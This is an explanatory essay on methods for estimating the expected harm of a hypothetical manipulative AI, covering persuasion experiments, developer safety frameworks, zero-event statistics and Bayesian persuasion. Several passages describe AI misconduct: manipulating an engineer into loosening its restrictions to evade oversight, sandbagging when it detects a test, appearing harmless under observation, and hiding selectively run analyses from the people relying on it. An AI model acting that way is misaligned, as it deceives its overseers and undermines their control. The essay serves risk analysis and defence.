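# Estimating the expected harm of a manipulative AI before one exists: methods and their limits

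## What is to be estimated, and who wants the number

A manipulative superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that can manipulate people far better than any human can, and does so. Nobody has built one, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to AI chat assistants, and researchers have measured how such conversations affect opinions. Those measurements are far from enough to establish how much damage a much more capable system might do. Companies deciding whether to release a model, governments writing rules for AI models, and forecasters trying to rank this danger against others would all like an estimate of that damage, expressed as an expected impact.

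### The quantity

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communication, without force or payment. A doctor might persuade a patient to give up smoking, for example. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, as when a caller poses as a bank's fraud department. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, draws the line in roughly the same place. It distinguishes influencing people without their full awareness or understanding from using honest, rational argument that leaves them authentically endorsing their new beliefs, but notes that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

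The disagreement matters in practice because experimenters generally measure how far people's agreement with a statement moved, which does not show whether the change was harmful. One experiment that Bengio and colleagues list lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, a change many would consider beneficial. Estimating harm therefore requires information beyond the size of the shift.

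Expected impact is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion has the same expected impact as a certain loss of $1 billion, although a government would prepare for them quite differently. For manipulation the sum breaks down, to a first approximation, into a chain of four factors:

**expected impact = P × N × e × c**

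- *P* is the probability, over some stated period, that such a system exists and tries to manipulate.
- *N* is the number of people it reaches.
- *e* is its effect on each person reached: the share whose belief or behaviour changes because of it.
- *c* is the harm that follows from each changed belief or act.

As an invented example, suppose a system has a 10% probability of appearing, would reach 20 million people with an effect of 2 percentage points, and would do $500 of harm for each person it changes. If it appears, it changes 400,000 people and does $200 million of harm. Multiplying that by the 10% probability gives an expected impact of $20 million.

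The probability *P* depends on whether anyone builds the system and whether it then attempts manipulation, either at a person's direction or on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, similarly distinguishes a malicious user from a misaligned model, meaning one that causes the harm autonomously. A forecast of malicious use depends mostly on who gets access, while a forecast of misalignment depends on what training produced and how well the developer supervises it, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

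Multiplying the average reach, effect and consequence gives the right average harm only if the three vary independently, and they probably won't. A system with an unusually large effect on each person would probably attract more users, and whoever controls it would aim it at the targets where a changed mind matters most. If the three factors rise together, the product of their averages is too low. Harm is also not always proportional to the number of people changed. In an election, ten thousand changed votes may make no difference to the result until one more tips it.

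Finally, the estimate needs a baseline, because it should count only the harm that the AI adds. Human propagandists, advertisers and fraudsters would cause some of the same harm without it. OpenAI's framework similarly requires outcomes to be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring them about, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.

### Small shifts in many people, or one decisive change of mind

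Manipulation could do great damage by influencing a whole population slightly or one well-placed person completely. The same four variables apply to both cases, but estimating them requires almost entirely different information in each.

In an election with 10 million voters and a margin of 100,000 votes, a manipulator needs to switch just over 50,000 people, or about 0.5% of voters, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. That requires an average effect of about half a percentage point among those reached if the manipulator reaches everyone, or five points if it reaches one voter in ten. The relevant data are therefore average effects over large groups, figures on how many people see a message and for how long, and evidence on whether the effect lasts until polling day. The natural units are votes, purchases or refused vaccinations. Converting these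 into deaths or money is a further step, and for an election it isn't obvious what the conversion would be.

Now suppose the target is an officer with authority over a weapon, an official who can move a central bank's reserves, or an engineer who can loosen the restrictions on an AI system. *N* is then one or a handful, and the effect to estimate is the chance that a particular person says yes, rather than a small average shift. The harm may run to billions of dollars, many deaths, or the loss of human control over an AI. Bengio and colleagues mention the last of these, saying that manipulative content could help an AI system evade oversight.

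Averages can mislead badly here. An approach that works on only 2% of the people who could grant some dangerous permission would hardly register as a shift in public opinion. But if there are fifty such people and any one of them is enough, the chance that at least one gives way is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This calculation assumes that the fifty decide independently and that the first to refuse doesn't raise the alarm, which is a poor assumption in a well-run institution. How poor depends on staff training, whether a second signature is needed and how quickly people report odd requests. Opinion surveys don't measure these factors. Records of fraud, espionage and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) are more relevant, as is evidence about the most susceptible people rather than the typical person.

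Reassuring evidence about one kind of harm therefore doesn't apply to the others. Strong evidence that mass campaigns barely move voters would have no bearing on the case of the engineer. And an AI that could persuade almost anyone in ten hours of conversation might still be useless for swinging an election if few voters would talk to it for ten minutes.

### What has been observed, and what has not

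There is now considerable evidence on how AI-written text and conversation affect people. Bengio and colleagues conclude that in experiments AI systems persuade at least as well as human non-experts and can match experts at writing static text. Their review covers work published before December 2025 and already understates how persuasive AI systems are, since they have now out-persuaded human experts in text chat. The experiments it tabulates report effects between 9 and 40 percentage points, but these figures aren't on a single scale because they measure different things, including errors people made in a task the AI was sabotaging, agreement with a policy, and belief in the answer to a trivia question.

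Outside the laboratory, criminals have used AI systems to extract money and sensitive information, political actors have used them to try to shift opinions, and some users of AI companions have become emotionally dependent on them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that real-world use of AI for manipulation is "documented but not yet widespread", and they find little systematic evidence that such use works better than what humans already produce. AI companies that investigated influence operations run with their own models found few signs that people had shared the content widely. Only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated.

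Nobody has documented AI manipulation doing damage on the scale of a society. There is no established case of an AI persuader deciding an election or talking a senior official into a catastrophe. The best-known AI incident of 2026, the breach of the company Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model, was an intrusion into computer systems.

It is unclear how reassuring the low figures for sharing and for AI-generated misinformation are. They describe content that somebody noticed and classified, and Bengio and colleagues stress that manipulation is difficult to detect. The figures also measure how far material spread, which is weak evidence about the effect of a private conversation with one target. However, Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect weaker effects in ordinary life than in experiments: distributing content often costs more than producing it, people outside a study have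 more to lose from being wrongly persuaded, and they hear competing views. They say the risk could rise sharply as developers train systems in ways that make them more persuasive and as users come to depend on them, or it could level off because of these obstacles, but they give no probability for either outcome. Realistic tests might narrow the range, but they raise an ethical problem because the experimenter would have to actually manipulate people.

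### Who needs an estimate, and what they use in its absence

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. Even a rough estimate of the expected impact would help them weigh these risks. Developers have a more immediate need, since they must decide what to test and whether to release each new model. They have reached opposite conclusions about manipulation, and none of them based its conclusion on a published estimate.

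OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each category from "low" to "critical". In April 2025 it removed persuasion, in a revision that *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented as a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most. To be tracked under the new version, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

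OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria. It added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The company said it would enforce its rules against using its products to manipulate political views, investigate misuse, and support standards and laws on labelling the source of content. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who saw a shift away from treating persuasion as a core risk and perhaps towards treating it as a matter for society and regulators.

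OpenAI's argument has some merit, because how much a propaganda campaign achieves depends heavily on platforms, newspapers and rival campaigns that no test of a model can capture. But its conclusion also depends heavily on how it defines severity. There is no agreed way to measure a stolen election in lives or dollars, so harm to a population's politics can fall outside the definition however likely it is. Manipulating one well-placed officer or engineer into a wrong decision, however, could plausibly cause losses large enough to meet it. OpenAI might answer that such harms mostly pass through weapons or cyberattacks, which it already tracks, and it does mention successful social engineering as part of long-range autonomy, another capability it keeps under study. Even so, OpenAI left manipulation off the 2025 framework's separate list of research categories, which is meant partly for capabilities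 that, like manipulation, need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, in September 2025, when it added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. Such a level is a threshold for what a model can do. To set one, a developer has to test the ability and judge where danger begins, but it doesn't have to estimate how much harm to expect.

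The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a companion to the EU AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and because of that listing OpenAI's documents cover the subject again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary under the Code and its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It describes harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behavior", gives influence operations and election interference as examples, and names the undermining of democratic processes among the harms. Its threshold for a systemic risk is also much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, since it includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50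 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident.

In the same document, OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories, but is "still in the early stages of developing an approach" for manipulation. It defines three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other categories, while manipulation has only a paragraph in which OpenAI describes the work as exploratory. OpenAI adds that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it.

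That is defensible for influence operations, since a campaign takes time and leaves traces across many accounts. It is much less convincing for a single decisive conversation, which may be over before anyone reviews it, and it cannot help if an unreleased model is manipulating the developer's own staff.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory counts persuasion and manipulation among its frontier risks. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) score this risk by how far a model shifts opinions through dialogue. Their latest round tests language models persuading other language models, and they report a training method that cuts the opinion-shift scores by up to 62%. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they concern only *e* in the chain, and the tests use models in place of people.

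OpenAI's position may still change. When it announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but in August 2026 it said it was rewriting that document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the rewrite to a new model, Astra, nearing the critical threshold for cyber capability. The changes described in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern monitoring, alignment, security and the computing power spent on understanding how the models reason, but not persuasion. When OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had crossed the cyber threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

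## What statistics can infer when no case has been observed

An accident can be possible even if none has been recorded. Surgeons, drug regulators and engineers often need to estimate the chance of an event they have never seen, and they have two standard rules for doing it. The rules seem to apply to AI manipulation, since nobody has documented a case of it causing society-wide damage.

### Two rules for zero events

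The older method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced. Suppose that the event has the same unknown chance of occurring in every trial, and that before the first trial every chance from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. After *n* trials without an event, the probability of one in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). That is 1/12, or about 8%, after 10 such trials, and 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, after 1,000.

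The "rule of three" gives an upper bound, rather than a best guess, for the rate of an event that has not occurred in *n* trials. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons with complication rates of zero, for samples of more than 30 patients. In smaller samples, the rule slightly overestimates the limit. For 0 events in 20 trials, it gives 15%, while *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), in a test of an AI evaluation method, calculates the exact limit as 13.9%.

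Neither rule uses anything else that is known about the case. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a new contrast agent for medical imaging that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%, and Laplace's rule puts it at 1/169, or 0.6%. But the old agent caused a reaction in only 0.15% of patients, and a doctor would expect the new one to be broadly similar. When Winkler and colleagues include that expectation in the starting assumptions (the "prior"), the estimate falls to 0.022%. With no observed events, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

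Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can make a real warning easier to dismiss. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a newborn girl who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound for the false-alarm rate gives a 1.8% chance that she has the disorder, while their best estimate of that rate gives 5.3%. A company that assumed the worst about the false-alarm rate of its manipulation detector would likewise underestimate the chance that the detector's first alarm was real.

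A clean record is also weaker evidence about rarer harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answer in a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. Someone who began with even odds between a harm rate of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 200 should now put only about 7% on the higher rate. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Readers can't make either calculation if the developer leaves out the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule doesn't even establish that the count was zero.

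### Why billions of harmless chats are weak evidence about the next model

Suppose people have held ten billion conversations with today's chat assistants and none has led to society-wide damage. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the risk of 3 in ten billion per conversation, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1 in ten billion.

These numbers are tiny, but people will hold another ten billion conversations. Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance of at least one disaster in the next *m* trials after *n* clean ones is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is about one half when *m* equals *n*. That figure deserves little trust because it rests on a prior with even odds that most conversations end in disaster. For the same ten billion clean conversations, the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 29%, and the prior that Winkler and colleagues used for the contrast agent gives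 about 3%.

These ten billion tests are also not really separate, because every copy of a model runs on the same weights (the numbers that training produced). If one copy would manipulate people under some rare condition, they all would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with the same problem in ordinary software, where a long run of failure-free tests may not be equivalent to as many independent ones.

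The bigger problem is that the next model will be a different system. All the calculations above assume exchangeability, meaning that past and future cases come from the same process, so their order doesn't matter. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that the next model will have an ability to manipulate that no earlier model had, and a 5% chance that such a model would do grave damage in its first year. The risk from the new ability is then 0.5%. Clean conversations with earlier models can push the risk in the other 90% of cases towards zero, but no number of them would lower the 0.5%.

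Engineers who assess self-driving cars face a milder version of this problem whenever they update the software or move a car to a new city. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. Testing would then have to start again with every update, so some researchers look for ways to reuse part of the earlier evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, combine the record from the new setting with a weighted amount of the old one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) lets the assessor state a partial belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related.

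In either case, someone has to assume how the new version relates to the old one. For a car, it is often reasonable to assume that a software update made it safer, since that was the update's purpose. That assumption is much harder to defend for a model whose developer has made it generally more capable, because its ability to persuade may have grown too.

If harm rises smoothly with capability, then not having observed moderate harm from today's models is evidence against catastrophe from the next one. That evidence is weaker if the next model is much more capable, or if manipulation becomes useful only above some level of skill.

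Deception weakens the evidence further. Kaur argues that a test's value depends on how much more often a dangerous system would fail it than a safe one, and notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. A system good at manipulating people would probably also be good at appearing harmless when observed. If a safe system and a dangerous one would both produce a clean record, then a clean record of any length is not evidence for either.

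More sophisticated methods have the same limit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a manageable set of test queries to the billions that a model will receive after release, and assumes that past queries are representative of future ones for many kinds of risk. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed, much as a naturalist might estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet on the list. Their method gives an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops.

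The guarantee holds for one system if the developer draws the test inputs independently from the conditions of real use, or from conditions that differ from them in a known way. It covers only the probability of a new failure, not how much harm it would do. A kind of failure with a one-in-a-million chance would barely affect the bound, even if it accounted for most of the expected harm.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

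A developer without useful statistics might instead argue from what it knows about the system that a disaster is very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that the argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means "the argument is sound", the full probability is:

**P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)**

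Suppose an argument gives a risk of one in a million but has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.000001 × 0.99, or about one in a million, to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total is therefore about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original estimate. Because 99% of that total comes from the possibility of a flaw, refining the original estimate would make almost no difference.

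Serious flaws in published research are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw may lie in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

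The closest parallel to an AI safety argument in Ord and colleagues' paper is a 1999 analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists estimated that the probability of it creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the analysis. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's own estimate was even lower, at under 1 in a trillion per year. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the formula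 needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument fails.

That estimate, P(*X* | not *A*), is the weak point of the method. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what value to give it for particle accelerators. For a manipulative AI, estimating it means asking how worried one would be without the developer's argument, which is close to the original question. Even so, the formula shows that a very small probability can mean little, because the argument behind it may be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

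Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw is more likely to mean the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher than an estimate close to zero. They don't consider the situation hopeless, because a second, independent argument lowers the total. In the illustration above, two independent arguments with a 1% chance of a flaw each would both fail only once in ten thousand cases, which brings the total down to about two in a million. Independence may be hard to achieve for AI, though, because two evaluations of the same model share a flaw if both assume that the model isn't hiding what it can do.

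### How one unlikely scenario can dominate the average

Expected impact weights each outcome by its harm as well as its probability, so a rare but very harmful outcome can make up most of the total. The figures below are invented examples of the harm a manipulative AI might do over ten years.

| Outcome | Probability | Harm | Contribution to expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 60% | $1 billion | $0.6 billion |
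| Serious | 30% | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| Severe | 9.9% | $100 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Catastrophic | 0.1% | $100 trillion | $100 billion |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **$113.5 billion** |

The median outcome is $1 billion of harm. The mean is $113.5 billion, and 88% of it comes from an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance. A government that plans for the median outcome would reject a $20 billion safeguard against all of this harm as far too expensive, even though the safeguard would cost less than a fifth of the mean harm.

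The mean, however, depends on the probability of the catastrophe, which is the hardest number to know. If that probability is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected impact falls to about $14.5 billion and the safeguard is no longer worth its price. No experiment with present-day models could distinguish between these two probabilities.

A distribution has a heavy tail when rare, very large losses make up much of its average. The usual form is a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*ᵅ. If α is 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as likely, so every tenfold step up in size adds the same amount to the average. If α is below 1, each step adds more than the last, and the average is limited only by how much a society can lose.

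Researchers have used such curves for other catastrophes. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) cites work that assumes power laws for deaths from biological attacks and for the size of solar flares, and a study that assumes a much thinner exponential tail for deaths from influenza. Records of smaller events provide some basis for each of these curves. There are few such records for AI manipulation, so the choice of curve would be close to a guess.

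Basing a decision entirely on the tail of the harm distribution invites the objection known as "Pascal's mugging", that someone could then demand any precaution by claiming a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But those probabilities cover AI disasters in general, and manipulation is only one route to them. Ord and colleagues give a reply that applies better to manipulation. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no plausible mechanism either way, the two possibilities cancel out. Manipulation has a plausible mechanism, so its tail risk doesn't cancel, although this argument doesn't show how large that risk is.

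### Whether to state a number at all

Beard and colleagues argue for giving a figure even when so much depends on guesses, because anyone who sets priorities among dangers, or accepts one risk to reduce another, needs to compare them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that rough probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Its example is the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers warned against without large statistical trials to draw on. A government that turns down the $20 billion safeguard has acted as though the expected benefit were smaller than that, whether or not anybody wrote down a probability. Writing one down lets others check whether the government treats similar risks alike. It also shows what to investigate, since in the table, doubling the probability of serious harm would add $3 billion to the mean, while doubling that of catastrophe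 would add $100 billion.

However, such numbers have a poor record. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and found that 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data, models or analytical arguments. Two groups that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research got probabilities more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Beard and colleagues also rated ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, usefulness, and accessibility to small research teams. None did well on everything, and the best performers, such as structured expert elicitation, were hard for small teams to use.

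Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied in a paper that he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He observes that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. In the table, the probability of more than $1 billion of harm is 40%, and that of more than $100 billion is 0.1%. Two forecasters who agreed on both probabilities could therefore publish figures for "catastrophe" that differ by a factor of 400 because they used different thresholds.

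Baum also argues that the numbers matter only when they affect a decision, and that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is good whatever the size of the risk. Requiring a second signature before anyone can loosen the restrictions on an AI system has almost no downside, since it takes little effort and also protects against human fraudsters. But delaying a useful model by a year has a large downside, so that decision depends on the size of the risk.

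In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accept Baum's point that more rigorous methods tend to be less accessible, but maintain that researchers could easily improve on both counts. Their original paper had already suggested some simple improvements, such as setting out the reasoning so that others can correct it, and reporting confidence separately from probability, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. For AI manipulation this separation seems essential. A government that reads "about 1%, with very low confidence" can see that it should look for better evidence as well as prepare, which it could not see from "about 1%" alone.

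Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when nobody knows the probabilities or people can't agree on them. Some decision rules for such cases need no probabilities. One is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With the table's figures, this means buying the safeguard, because a $20 billion bill is better than a $100 trillion loss. But the choice would be the same even if the catastrophe had a probability of one in ten billion, so anyone could control the decision by adding a worse scenario to the list.

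Ranges are a less drastic alternative. In conservative Bayesian inference, which assessors of self-driving cars use, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then takes the least favourable result among all the priors that fit those beliefs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) connects this with other methods that use imprecise probabilities. Even a wide range is enough to make a decision if every value in it favours the same action. But Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying the extremes of several ranges overstates the uncertainty, since the factors are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once.

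It can also help to ask how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the safeguard to pay for itself. The other three outcomes account for $13.5 billion of expected harm, so the catastrophe must contribute at least another $6.5 billion, which requires a probability of about 1 in 15,000. A developer who puts the probability at 1 in 10,000 and a critic who puts it at 1 in 100 should therefore both buy the safeguard, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

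## Theoretical arguments about how persuasive any system could be

The catastrophes that are easiest to imagine involve an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If human psychology makes such a system impossible, forecasters can give the worst outcomes a much lower probability. They therefore need to know whether persuasion has a limit and, if so, how far that limit is above what the best human persuaders can achieve.

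The upper limit on persuasiveness matters more for some targets than for others. If a persuader already changes the minds of 10% of the people it reaches, a perfect one would change at most ten times as many. But if a skilled human has a 1-in-1,000 chance of talking a particular officer into misusing a weapon, a perfect persuader would make that misuse a thousand times as likely.

### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

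The best-known argument for a low ceiling on persuasion comes from evolution. *Epistemic Vigilance*, by Sperber, Clément and colleagues, claims that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation because they depend so heavily on communication. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that these mechanisms work well and that people are not generally gullible. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he reasoned that communication survives only if both sides benefit on average. If listening did more harm than good, listeners would evolve to stop, much as cave-dwelling animals lose their sight.

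Mercier's example of failed communication is the conflict between a foetus and its mother over food. The foetus has no honest way to signal how much it needs, so both produce huge amounts of hormones and the foetus ends up with about the same share as before. If people respond to AI persuasion in this way, they will resist more as AI systems try harder to persuade them, and the extra effort will have little effect.

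Mercier also rejects the idea that liars and listeners have been in an arms race that began with gullible humans. He thinks our ancestors were probably more like chimpanzees, which generally ignore a person who points to where something is. Humans became more open as they got better at checking what others told them. On this view, people who can't check a claim ignore it by default. Mercier agreed with his interviewer that the limit of persuasiveness is probably not far above that of the most charismatic humans, although he said he knew little about language models.

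A common objection is that these defences evolved in a very different world. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* points out that our ancestors didn't receive frequent messages from competing strangers through mass media, so the failure of modern propaganda is weak evidence of how evolution shaped our minds. The interviewer compared persuasive content to junk food, which exploits tastes that once kept people healthy. Mercier replied that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. But an error of that size is enough to make much of a population overweight, so a small mismatch could still do widespread harm.

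More importantly, vigilance doesn't block every message. Mercier's *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) describes people as "largely immune to mass persuasion", but says they accept messages that clash with their beliefs if the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. An AI assistant that had given sound advice for years and could answer every objection would meet both conditions. The evolutionary argument therefore gives much stronger reason to expect people to resist broadcast propaganda than to expect them to resist a trusted adviser.

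Evolution also acted on persuaders, since ancestors who could win allies and mates probably had more children. A talent for advanced mathematics would have made little difference, so humans may be close to the limit in persuasion but far from it in mathematics. However, evolution could only improve persuaders who had a human memory and held one conversation at a time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems beat expert humans in text chat, but that coached debaters matched the AI when it had to write at human speed and length.

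Another argument is that social outcomes are too noisy for skill to matter much. A strong chess player beats a weak one almost every time, but a politician's success also depends on the economy, scandals and timing. Most famous leaders rose to power only once or twice, so it is hard to tell how much of their success was due to talent. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum post that ranks possible persuasive abilities from below human level to total control of behaviour, gives the example of Rasputin. He gained influence over the Tsar and Tsarina largely because they believed he could heal their son, and less susceptible people ended it by murdering him.

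*Levels of superpersuasion* also argues that intelligence can't make up for every restriction on what a system can see and do. A superhuman chess program that could use only half its pieces would lose to a mediocre player, and an AI limited to 500 words might be similarly handicapped. The post puts the likely ceiling at an AI that is as charismatic as the most persuasive people in history and can also talk to huge numbers of people, adapting its case to each. Such an AI would fall far short of mind control but still go far beyond anything a human has done.

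### The best possible sender and a rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) derive an exact limit on what a persuader can achieve. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must report the full results.

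With no investigation, the judge always acquits, because a 30% chance of guilt is too low. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, this gives:

| | Implicated | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
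| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| **Total** | **60** | **40** | **100** |

Half of the implicated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all of them. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

No investigation can do better, because a rational person's possible beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to her starting belief. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. More generally, suppose someone starts with a belief *p* and acts only if it reaches a higher level *t*. If the persuader succeeds in a share *q* of cases, those cases alone contribute at least *q* × *t* to the average, so *q* can't exceed *p*/*t*. This limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, for the judge, and about 1% for an engineer who sees a 1% chance that loosening an AI's restrictions is safe and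 would need to be 95% sure.

The limit doesn't depend on the sender's intelligence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much in this set-up as under any other rules of communication, including rules that permit lying. Being allowed to lie doesn't help a prosecutor facing a rational judge who knows lying is allowed, because she gives the prosecutor's claims less weight.

The evidence also tends to move her towards the truth, even with the best possible prosecutor. Among the 70 innocent defendants, her average belief in guilt falls from 30% to 21%, because she puts the probability of guilt at 50% for 30 of them and zero for the other 40.

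### Why manipulation can break the limit

A later review by Kamenica (2019) describes the receivers in these models as people who understand how information is generated and react to it rationally. A successful manipulator makes at least one of these assumptions false.

Suppose the prosecutor secretly fabricates evidence against the 40 defendants whom the investigation would have cleared. The judge still believes that only three in seven innocent people are implicated, so she puts the chance of guilt at 50% whenever she sees incriminating evidence. She now convicts all 100 defendants. She reasons as well as before, but she is wrong about where the evidence came from.

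An AI could mislead someone without forging anything, by running twenty analyses and presenting the one that supports its case as if it had run no others. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result still holds if the prosecutor can conceal findings, but only if the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify what the prosecutor does tell her. Someone who relies on an AI to do the research may be unable to find out which analyses it ran or to verify what it reports.

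The model also assumes that both sides start with the same belief. If half of defendants were guilty but the judge thought 30% were, the same investigation would lead her to convict 71% of all defendants without any lies. A manipulator who knew where a target's beliefs were wrong could look for similar opportunities.

Forecasters would also struggle to calculate the limit for real decisions. *Bayesian persuasion*, an online discussion in which an economist applies the model to persuasive AI, includes the objection that in most cases nobody could define all the possible states of the world. A persuader can also raise a possibility that the target had never considered, and so had never given a probability.

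The limit is therefore more useful for designing defences than for predicting what an AI could do. An institution can make its staff more like the judge by showing them how the evidence was produced and having someone else check it. The limit then protects them to the extent that these measures work.

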